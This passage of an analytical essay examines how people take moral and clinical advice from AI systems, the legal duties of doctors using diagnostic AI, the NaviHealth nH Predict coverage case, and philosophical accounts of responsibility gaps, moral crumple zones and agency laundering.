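Good reasons may have had an effect even though the difference was not statistically significant. The reported averages imply people moved about 10 points with good reasons and 7 with none. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests the true advantage of good reasons could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 7 points. The apparent backfire from absurd reasons is also uncertain, because the researchers hadn't predicted it and no group answered twice without advice.

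Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it "seems good enough". A bare recommendation may instead have prompted people to think again and supply the reason themselves, since the selfish reason for selling the laptop online, an extra $100, is obvious. However, participants who got good reasons were more likely to report that the advice had raised new considerations and made them rethink, yet the study did not detect a larger shift toward the advice among them.

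Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas in which one person might have to die to save several. A control group answered without hearing other answers. The others first heard answers from actors posing as participants, from a supposed AI system, or from the same system with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against common moral opinion. People conformed much more to the AI system when it gave reasons than when it didn't (d = 0.80). When it gave reasons, they conformed to it about as much as to the human majority.

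The participants also wrote down their answers privately. Among those who faced the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI system that gave reasons and 0.8% for the one that didn't. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. The low figures suggest that people weren't pretending to agree with the machine. But the figure was lowest for the system that influenced people least, so matching spoken and written answers don't by themselves show that people were persuaded.

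Venerina and colleagues describe their measure of conformity inconsistently. They write that the scripted answers opposed those of the control group, but also that they measured conformity as closeness to answers derived from that group. They are also inconsistent about whether the scripts favoured sacrificing one person to save more. These problems make the large effect weaker evidence than its size suggests.

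If the effect is real, it conflicts with the third British experiment. The type of dilemma probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Landes, Francis and Everett report that Krügel and colleagues used a life-and-death dilemma and also found that a justification made no difference. How credible the answer seems without reasons may matter more. AdviceAI had already given sensible advice, and keeping the extra $100 is an ordinary suggestion. In Moscow, a synthetic voice gave shocking answers without explanation, and some participants assumed that it hadn't finished training. Reasons may have made its answers seem worth considering. This would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

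To study which advisers people choose, Park and colleagues gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. People said they would ask the third adviser in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%.

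This shows some interest in reasons and in hearing the other side. But when two advisers recommended the same favoured option, whose values they appealed to made no detectable difference (31% against 29%). In that respect, the result is closer to the British one than the Russian one. The preference for the opposing adviser also faded when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend.

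### Taking advice and giving up the decision

Most of this looks like people taking modest amounts of advice. Even after reading a selfish recommendation, participants in the third British experiment leaned towards the altruistic option on average. Park and colleagues found that people declined all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whether to let one act for them. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse an AI adviser's help with consulting and drafting messages. None of these participants handed over their moral lives as Maria did, though a short experiment with invented dilemmas could hardly have shown it if they had.

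The evidence supports a worry about carelessness. People followed an adviser they had just rated as poor, and many denied that the advice had affected their answers. People who don't realise that advice has influenced them are unlikely to check whether they had good reason to follow it.

None of the studies followed people over time, so they provide very little evidence about loss of skill. Researchers would need to compare people who had used an AI adviser for months with people who hadn't, giving both groups unfamiliar dilemmas without the adviser to see who could still work out an answer and explain it. For now, the fear of moral deskilling is reasonable but based mostly on comparisons with other skills.

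The woman who stayed to finish her project is still answerable for staying. Her partner, who had hoped she would take the new job, can ask why she turned it down. If all she can say is that a chatbot told her to, she can't justify her decision to someone it affects. But it doesn't much matter that a chatbot first suggested she talk to her colleagues if she can explain that three of them had planned their year around her.

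## Professionals who must follow or override the system

A woman who follows a chatbot's advice about her job mostly takes the risk herself, but a doctor who follows a diagnostic system takes a risk on behalf of a patient, to whom she owes competent care. Suppose a radiologist reads Ruth's routine mammogram as normal, but the hospital's AI system marks one area as suspicious. If the radiologist sends Ruth home and the area turns out to be cancer, people will ask why she ignored the warning. But if she orders an unnecessary biopsy and the wound becomes infected, they will ask why she didn't trust her own reading.

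Doctors could be legally liable whether they follow an AI system or override it, as Aiersilan (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* reports that Johns Hopkins business professor Christopher Myers and two co-authors call this an almost superhuman burden. A typical complaint from doctors about AI is, "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

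The radiologist's position isn't quite impossible, because negligence depends on whether her decision was reasonable when she made it, not on how it turned out. But she needs to know what counts as a reasonable response to the system.

### Whether better accuracy creates a duty

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicted that once a machine was demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, malpractice law would require doctors and hospitals to use it. A doctor who then overrode it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk".

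Froomkin and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States, did not welcome the prospect. Hospitals would need fewer specialists, so they would train fewer, and new systems would learn mostly from the diagnoses of older ones. If a system kept misreading a set of symptoms and doctors treated patients accordingly, there might be no data to reveal the mistake. The researchers therefore proposed changing the law so that competent diagnosis requires meaningful participation by a doctor. They admitted that this would be expensive, and that society's interest in keeping doctors involved can conflict with a patient's interest in the best result.

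Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, denies that better accuracy is enough to create such a duty in English law, which judges doctors by two tests. The first comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. The doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. *Bolitho* (1997), in which a child died after a doctor did not intubate him, added the second test, that this opinion must have a logical basis.

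Under *Bolam* alone, a radiologist who never used AI would not be negligent as long as enough respectable colleagues also avoided it. *Bolitho* leaves room for the duty that Froomkin and colleagues predicted, because a court could decide that those colleagues no longer had a good reason to avoid AI. Berz thinks a system's better average would not be enough to show this. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient, and a good average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients resemble a system's training data and 100 don't. If doctors correctly diagnose 80% of each group, and the system correctly diagnoses 92% of the first group but only 60% of the second, using the system raises overall accuracy to almost 89% but gives 20 more people in the second group a wrong diagnosis.

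The point about individual doctors gets weaker as the gap in accuracy between the system and doctors widens. Microsoft's system was right more than twice as often as generalists on difficult published cases, so few generalists could plausibly claim to be more accurate than it. The point about minorities remains, but it supports following the system for some patients and not for others. A doctor can do that only if someone has told her where the system fails.

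### When a doctor may, must or must not rely on a system

Berz therefore argues that a doctor's duties depend on two stages of transparency. Pre-deployment transparency means the doctor can learn, before using a system, what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. Post-deployment interpretability means she can learn about a particular output. For Ruth's scan, the system might show which area it marked, how uncertain it is and whether Ruth differs from the patients in its training data.

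With these in place, Berz's conditions are roughly as follows:

- A doctor may use a system if regulators have approved it, it suits the patient and the patient has given valid consent.
- She must normally use it, or explain why not, if a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for England's health service, has also endorsed it and she has the pre-deployment information. A good explanation might be that the system was unavailable, that the patient fell outside its intended scope or that the patient refused. General unease is not enough.
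- She must take a particular output seriously, and justify departing from it, if she can also understand in clinical terms why the system produced it.
- She must not rely on an unapproved system, use one outside its scope or blindly accept an output that contradicts other clinical signs. If the illness could be grave and the output has no discernible rationale, she may have to investigate further.

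The last condition matters most when the system finds nothing. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a tool has missed a brain tumour. NICE's endorsement would help show that she acted reasonably, but not if she ignored symptoms that the tool's analysis did not cover. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

The interpretability requirement is the most debatable part of this, since doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain if trials show that they work. If equally good trials showed that a system was reliable for women like Ruth, it is hard to see why a radiologist could disregard it merely because it gave no reasons. Berz's best answer is that a doctor needs some explanation of the output to recognise an exception. Explanations are useful for that, but a good description of when the system fails might serve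 the same purpose.

Berz also leaves out generative AI, although the article cites Microsoft's system, which uses language models, as an example of superior performance. A fluent explanation from such a model shouldn't by itself satisfy the condition, because it may not describe how the model actually reached its decision.

### What courts may infer from missing records

Suppose Ruth develops cancer two years later and sues, but the hospital has deleted the system's output. Normally she has to prove both that the hospital was negligent and that the negligence harmed her. The error alone won't prove negligence, because even good systems miss some cancers and raise false alarms.

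Courts can, however, hold missing evidence against the party who should have kept it. Berz cites *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, by contrast, a missing call log did not count against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Ruth's position would therefore be stronger if the hospital had a duty to keep the output. Even then, the court might infer only that the system had flagged her scan, and she would still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference.

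The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed its rules for such systems, including this one, and the rule doesn't bind hospitals in England. Six months is also short, since a missed cancer can take longer to discover. Berz would have doctors record both the output and how they weighed it. A court should be suspicious of a hospital that deletes such a record. It is harder to blame a hospital for lacking an explanation that nobody could have extracted from the system, though the hospital did choose to buy that system.

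### Three ways to handle one mammogram

The radiologist has to act long before any court is involved. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) begin with a scan much like Ruth's. They argue that deferring to the system, overruling it and asking a second doctor all fail as general rules.

How common breast cancer is determines what deferring would mean for Ruth. Berz gives figures for women who, like her, have no symptoms: about 1% have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it flags nine of the ten who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who don't. A flagged woman therefore has about a 9% chance of cancer, and presumably less if a radiologist has read her scan as normal. If the hospital's system performs like this, deferring can mean treating the flag as a reason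 for another test, but it can't mean believing that Ruth has cancer. It's easy to justify an ultrasound on those odds, but not surgery.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor whose diagnosis the system contradicts must consult another doctor. If the system agrees with the doctor, nobody has to do anything more. They argue that doctors settle disagreements by exchanging reasons, which a machine can't do. They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before she can discuss it. The first doctor couldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, because nobody could hold the dead colleague responsible for it.

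Ruth's scan would go to another radiologist. This may not help if the two radiologists make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right 80% of the time disagreed with a more accurate system about 260 patients, and the system was right about 180 of them. If a second doctor, equally accurate but with independent errors, settled every disagreement, 208 of them would get the right diagnosis. But a scan that misleads one radiologist may well mislead another. If the second doctor were right about only half of the 180 patients whom the first got wrong, and 90% of the 80 whom the first got right, the total would fall to 162, and the hospital would do better to follow the system. It can at least have the second radiologist read the scan before hearing the first one's opinion.

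The rule also ignores cases where the doctor and the system are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand, replying to Kempt and Nagel, argue that agreement needs justifying too. The objection is fair, but getting a second opinion on every scan would lose a hospital most of the time the system saves. The hospital could instead recheck a random sample of the scans on which doctor and system agree.

The third procedure lets the radiologist override the system if she records a reason. The American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the EU AI Act all call for people to be able to override medical AI, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that such texts don't specify when people should do so. Overriding a system can also be dangerous. In 2015 a roller coaster crashed at Alton Towers, an English theme park, and seriously injured five people after someone overruled its computerised safety system.

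Having to write down a reason would make the radiologist look again at the marked area. She might write that it is a scar from an earlier operation and hasn't changed since the last scan, which a colleague could check. If she wrote only "Looks fine to me", the colleague would have very little to check. The hospital could also count how many women later had cancer after a radiologist dismissed their flag as a scar, and so learn which exceptions to trust. Myers and his colleagues similarly want hospitals to track outcomes and share what they learn with doctors.

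But if radiologists must write a paragraph to override the system and need only click once to agree with it, tired radiologists will agree. The hospital should therefore ask for a reason whenever a radiologist changes her own reading to match the system's. She may also worry that a recorded override will become evidence against her. Aiersilan suggests that hospitals formally protect doctors who critically override a flawed recommendation. But she can't be sure in advance that the recommendation is flawed, so this would help her little. The protection should cover any override for which she had a good reason at the time, even if it turns out badly.

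The best procedure for Ruth probably combines these. The radiologist records her own reading before seeing the system's, then examines the marked area. If she has a specific reason to dismiss the mark, she writes that reason down. Otherwise, she orders a low-risk test or asks a colleague to read the scan.

Doctors and AI systems can disagree about which risk to take, as well as about what a scan shows. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient is afraid of another bleed. One choice guards against the clot and the other against bleeding, so whoever reads scans more accurately is not necessarily the better judge of which to choose. A second opinion might also take too long.

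Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor might settle on a short course of the drug. That could be sensible, but a compromise between two recommendations isn't necessarily safer. The patient could bleed and still have the clot. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. A hospital can still decide in advance who must review the case next and what they must write down, while leaving the decision to them.

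### What the patient may know and refuse

English doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz infers that doctors needn't explain how an AI system works, but that patients are entitled to know when it plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. Ruth's radiologist may also have to tell her if the system is known to perform worse for women like her. Berz thinks this duty may not arise if nobody has tested the system on such women. This is doubtful, because many patients would also consider the lack of testing significant, and a doctor could mention it in one sentence.

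If the radiologist still disagrees with the system after looking again, she should tell Ruth. Berz objects that patients can't judge between a doctor and a machine when they aren't equipped to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask Ruth whether the marked area is cancer. But once Ruth has an estimate of the chances, she is the best judge of whether she would rather risk an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer.

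Ruth may refuse the biopsy whoever recommends it. She may also ask the radiologist not to use AI at all, and Berz counts an informed refusal as a good reason for not using an endorsed system. Ruth's refusal is informed only if she knows that it may make a missed cancer more likely. Objecting after the system has flagged her scan is more complicated, because the radiologist can't honestly act as though she hadn't seen the warning. The radiologist can explain the warning, accept Ruth's decision and record it.

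### An employee who may not override

Ruth's radiologist can choose how to respond, but some employees can't. NaviHealth, owned by the American company UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home care for health insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with six million others in a database. Ross and Herman (2023), investigating for the news site STAT, describe Dolores Millam, whose doctor ordered her to keep her weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. Her insurer stopped paying a few days after that, when she still couldn't get to the toilet by herself. Her bill came to almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should have paid for all her treatment.

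NaviHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database that cites documents STAT obtained. If the 1% target applied to each patient, it would allow less than four hours' leeway on a 15-day stay. If it applied to the average across a case manager's patients, she could keep one patient longer than predicted only by sending others home sooner.

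A former case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind with paperwork. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by patients and their families alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated, regardless of what the patient needed. The company says the tool is only a guide and that medical directors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let two contract claims proceed but held that federal law barred most of the others, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

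An employer can have good reasons to forbid overrides, since employees may override an accurate system at the wrong times or to favour patients they like. A ban is easier to defend when employees can refer exceptions to someone with the power to decide, or when it covers only the more dangerous kind of override. For example, a hospital could forbid nurses to dismiss a sepsis warning but let them call a doctor when the system gives no warning.

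Suppose a case manager works under a stricter ban. If she merely thinks that a patient would benefit from two more days, she may usually comply. The insurer has the right to decide what it covers within the law, and she may be the one who is mistaken. She still owes the patient an accurate record. Exaggerating the patient's symptoms to get a longer prediction would help one patient, but it would hide the algorithm's error from anyone who later compared its predictions with the records, and it could mislead the next nurse.

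She owes the patient more once she has a specific reason to think the prediction is wrong, such as a doctor's order like the one in Millam's case. She should then send her employer a written objection. Her duty to object is stronger than a patient's duty to report an error because she sees many cases, is paid for her time and helps carry out the decision.

The case manager's objection may achieve nothing before the payments stop, so she should also warn the patient. The patient needs to know at least that she can appeal, what the deadline is, and that her doctor's order is important evidence. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. This suggests that telling a patient about her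 right to appeal could be worth thousands of dollars to her, though it doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The case manager needn't volunteer every disagreement she has with her employer, but she must not present the discharge date as her own clinical judgment.

She should refuse if complying would mean doing something seriously wrong herself, such as certifying that a woman who can't reach the toilet is safe to live alone. An employer's rule doesn't cancel the duties that doctors and nurses themselves have to patients. On Berz's account, a doctor who blindly followed an output against clear clinical signs could be negligent, and the hospital's instruction to follow it would be a poor excuse.

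The case manager may lose her job if she refuses to sign the form, and a colleague may sign it the next day. She doesn't have to take that risk over a minor disagreement. If she does refuse, she will help the patient more by recording why. If she needs to keep the job, she can still write down what she saw and give the patient the appeal form.

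## Who is responsible when a person relied on AI

Suppose a case manager signs a patient's discharge form, and the patient falls at home the next day. The case manager can say that an algorithm set the date and that her employer forbade her to change it. Her employer can reply that a qualified nurse signed the form. The engineers who built the algorithm may be unable to explain why it predicted such a short stay. Some of these people may be making bad excuses. But some philosophers think that when a system has learned its own rules, everyone involved can have a valid excuse, so that nobody is to blame.

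### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in a manual what the machine will do, and so passes control of it to the operator. If someone burns her house down with an ordinary candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, for example if a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole.

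Now suppose that the vehicle drives itself and learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross. It too falls into a hole. The technician did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about it.
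2. What a learning system does depends on what it has picked up from data or its surroundings, and not only on what its makers wrote.
3. So its makers can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Its users often can't either, because it works too fast for them to check or has information they lack.
5. The system itself can't deserve blame.
6. So when such a system does harm, it may be that nobody deserves blame.

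The claim about users is convincing. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system.

The claim about makers is weaker. Matthias was thinking largely of machines that keep learning while in use, such as a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves someone waiting for half an hour. An organisation can instead stop a system from learning after its training and test that version before using it. It still can't tell from the network why the system produced a particular output, but it can estimate how often the system is wrong and about whom. Matthias replies, correctly, that statistics are no guarantee against errors, but people can be to blame for a risk without knowing who will suffer from it, as drunk drivers are.

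The argument also doesn't excuse people who could have understood a system but didn't try, such as the Arkansas officials who couldn't explain their own care formula.

### Tracing blame back to the choice to rely

Even if nobody controlled the harmful output, somebody may have controlled the decision to use the system. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's version of this reply, which holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. On his view, a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by computerised lottery is as responsible for the outcome as if its staff had thrown darts at a board.

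Lang and colleagues think this doesn't cover every case. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a more accurate AI system is confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Unlike the hospital, the radiologist used the system to help him decide what to do. Lang and colleagues therefore think that some of the responsibility for the result belongs to nobody.

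Even if the radiologist reasonably believed the system, he is to blame if the remaining chance of cancer justified a biopsy. The example shows a gap in responsibility only if skipping the biopsy was also reasonable, perhaps because the patient was too frail for it.

Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, argues that people who decide with the help of AI must evaluate their reasons for believing it. Suppose you have to decide whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and a classifier with a high success rate identifies it as probably a dog. But the classifier has learned to recognise wolves in pictures by the snow behind them, and its success rate holds only for pictures like those. Babushkina thinks that a user may be blameworthy for her own ignorance unless someone has deceived or forced her. Expecting users to evaluate their reasons is fair when they choose the system,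 but much less fair to a caseworker whose employer tells her that the software is 98% accurate, since she has no access to the tests.

Control can also lie with someone who is absent when the harm happens. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that soldiers can control a weapon they can't call back by setting limits in advance on where it operates and what it may attack. Wood compares this to a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visitor with a medical condition suffers. The owner controlled the thermostat but forgot about his visitor. By contrast, someone whose job is to press a button before each attack may not understand the machine or the situation well enough to have control.

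### Negligence and errors that people can foresee

Makers and deployers of an AI system can be negligent, but usually only if they could have foreseen the harm. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele’s Digital Zygote*, doubt that developers can tell which outputs are foreseeable, because training starts from random numbers, uses randomly chosen batches of data and ends in one of a vast number of possible networks. In one of their examples, a spam filter blocks an email reporting a child's positive HIV test, so the parents never start treatment and the child dies. They argue that developers must be responsible either for everything their networks do or for nothing. They add that human actions are just as hard to sort into foreseeable and unforeseeable, so the technology has not created a new gap in responsibility.

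But a developer doesn't have to foresee that particular email. If she knows that her filter blocks one genuine message in 1,000, she can be almost certain that some of these will be important. Instead of deleting blocked messages, she can put them in a folder where people will find them. She may be negligent if she deletes them, but not if she takes every reasonable precaution, so developers need not be responsible for either every harm or none. Søgaard and Stamatiou are right, though, that good precautions don't prevent all harm, and if there is a responsibility gap, it is limited to the harm that remains when everyone has been careful.

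### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that there is no gap even there. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to responsible people, there is no gap. If we can't, and machines aren't fit to blame, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, and again there is no gap.

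Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* agrees that imperfect knowledge and control can't be the whole problem, because people constantly act under these limits and still hold one another responsible. They add that this practice needs a justification, which is that being held responsible makes people better at acting responsibly. A caseworker who has to explain a bad decision may consider the next one more carefully. Questioning a caseworker who could not have done anything differently has no such benefit.

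Tigard is right that a harm for which nobody deserves blame isn't always a defect in our morality, since some harms are just accidents. But the victim of a wrong decision may want something other than blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. There is no such gap in the movements of the planets, because we don't need anyone to be responsible for them. A person whose benefits stop does need someone to answer for it, because an office stopped the benefits and claimed the right to do so.

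### Answering without being at fault

Matthias counts people as responsible if others may rightly blame them or ask them to explain themselves. The requirement of control is plausible for blame but much less so for having to explain oneself. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who drives carefully but, through bad luck, kills a child. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

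Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She can meet that obligation fully and still be answerable. This draws support from the legal philosopher John Gardner's argument that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. For example, a parent who has good reason to take the children to the beach but can't do it today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

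When an AI system does harm, designers, testers, managers and users may all meet Kiener's condition, which leaves too many responsible people. It isn't practical to question all of them, and it seems unfair to pick one. Kiener proposes that someone take responsibility, so that others can hold that person answerable without being arbitrary. Lang and colleagues similarly want doctors, hospitals and developers each to take on some responsibility for errors that are nobody's fault. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares developers to the parents of a child who has broken something. Goetze argues that developers should apologise, explain and repair the damage, and should replace the system if they can't explain how it decides.

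Kiener suggests that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, there would be little need to look for someone to blame, unless their answers revealed a fault. This seems too generous to organisations, because a company could employ people to apologise for each error and never fix the cause. But when an error is nobody's fault, an answer and a remedy are probably all that a victim can fairly demand.

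### Gap and diffusion in a two-step decision

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines responsibility exactly for decisions that people make in a fixed order, each knowing the earlier choices. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever anyone did afterwards. There is a responsibility gap if the bad outcome happens and nobody is responsible in this sense, and diffusion if more than one person is.

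One example of a responsibility gap is a petition for clemency. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board supports his petition and the governor then grants it. If the board turns down an innocent prisoner, the governor cannot save him. But the board couldn't have guaranteed his life either, since the governor might have refused, so nobody is responsible for his execution. If the board supports him and the governor refuses, the governor alone is responsible.

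They illustrate diffusion of responsibility with two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. When both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other.

The order of decisions can affect who is responsible. Suppose a woman and two men enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. If all three choose their costumes independently and neither man matches the woman, there is a responsibility gap. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man could match her, so both men are responsible. It can therefore help to give the last decision to someone who can still prevent a failure, but it doesn't always, since reversing the order of the board and the governor leaves the same gap. Jiang and Naumov also prove that there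 is no efficient general method for checking whether a mechanism has gaps or diffusion.

These definitions measure control and do not account for what people knew or why they acted. A board that rejected an innocent man's petition without reading it would bear serious blame, whatever the governor might have done.

### Crumple zones and agency laundering

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

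At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room gave the operators misleading information, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error, though managers had for weeks tolerated the faulty pipe that set it off. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots. The pilots, who were more used to monitoring an aircraft than flying one, stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that an autopilot officially works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so only the pilot seems to have failed even when the handover itself causes the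 crash.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and being in a crumple zone doesn't make someone innocent. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, video showed the safety driver looking down. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the self-driving mode had switched off the car's own emergency braking. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, says that responsibility isn't a pie that people divide into slices. The driver may deserve blame for looking away, but this doesn't reduce the blame that others deserve for disabling the emergency braking.

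People don't always blame the person closest to an accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A deployer can also use a system to hide its own part in a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering. ("Agency" here means being the one who acts, not a government body.) On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when:

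- it is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
- it gives another process, person or body a causal part in them;
- it presents that process, person or body as, for instance, neutral or reliable;
- this obscures how far it caused the results itself; and
- it therefore fails to account properly for them.

Their simplest example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so he appoints a committee of people he knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, he says it was the committee's decision. If he had appointed the committee because he believed in democratic government, he would have done nothing wrong, even if he had expected the same result. He would then owe his colleagues only an explanation of why he set it up.

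Rubel and colleagues regard Facebook's advertising system as a clear case. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that the system let advertisers target more than 2,200 users through an openly antisemitic category and suggested ways to reach a larger audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the category from what users wrote in their profiles, and said it had never intended or anticipated this use. That was probably true, but the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with very little human monitoring.

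Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap because someone is always responsible. It can also create a crumple zone. The definition allows the party that appears responsible to be a person, so an office could launder its decisions through its own staff by announcing that a trained caseworker reviews each one.

### Blame for following a system that one had to follow

A caseworker who had to follow the system may have a justification, meaning that she acted rightly given what she could know, or an excuse, meaning that she acted wrongly but doesn't deserve blame. She might be excused, for example, because she couldn't have known better or would have lost her livelihood by refusing. If Gardner and Kiener are right, she may still have to answer to the person she harmed, whichever defence she has.

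The defence available to a person who relied on an AI system depends on why she had to follow it. Suppose the system is clearly more accurate than she is, she has no particular reason to doubt it in this case, and there is no easy way to check further. Then she ought to follow it, and she has a justification for doing so even if it turns out to be wrong. We can't consistently tell her to follow the system and then blame her because this was one of the few cases it gets wrong.

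An employer's order, by contrast, can justify what an employee does in minor matters, but it can at most excuse her when the act is seriously wrong. The excuse is weaker the greater the harm, and stronger the more she would lose by refusing. It also covers only what the employer ordered, so a rule that she must approve the output doesn't excuse her for keeping quiet about an error.

### One wrong decision and four caseworkers

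In the earlier example, a benefits office's system gets 2% of cases wrong, where caseworkers used to get 5% wrong. Colin receives a disability benefit of £500 a month. His physiotherapist writes that she has discharged him because more sessions would not help. The system treats "discharged" as "recovered" and recommends stopping the benefit. Helen, a caseworker, approves the recommendation. Colin wins his appeal after four months, by which time he has lost £2,000 and fallen behind with his rent.

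In one version of the story, Helen has 30 seconds for each case. In a seven-hour day she approves 840 recommendations, about 17 of them wrong. Reading the letters properly would take five minutes a case, so the office would need ten caseworkers to do the work it gives her. On Jiang and Naumov's definition she is responsible for all 17 errors, because she could have rejected each recommendation. But she has an excellent excuse, because she couldn't know which ones to reject. She still has to answer for her signature, if it states that she reviewed the file, and for whether she told anyone that the checks were worthless. Her managers are to blame for Colin's loss if they knew, or should have known, that nobody could find such an error in 30 seconds. If they tell Colin that an experienced caseworker examined his claim, they are using Helen to make their decision look properly reviewed and to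 take the blame for it.

In another version, Helen has plenty of time and is allowed to override the system. The physiotherapist's letter is on her desk, and she understands it. She approves the recommendation anyway because the system is usually right. Its general reliability doesn't justify her approval, because she can see what went wrong in this case. She has no excuse either, and she is to blame. She owes Colin an explanation and should help to put things right. The office is still answerable for using a system that misreads such letters, and may be to blame if it had ignored earlier complaints about the system. If Helen had had only a vague feeling that Colin was still ill, and no way to check, she would have been right to approve the recommendation.

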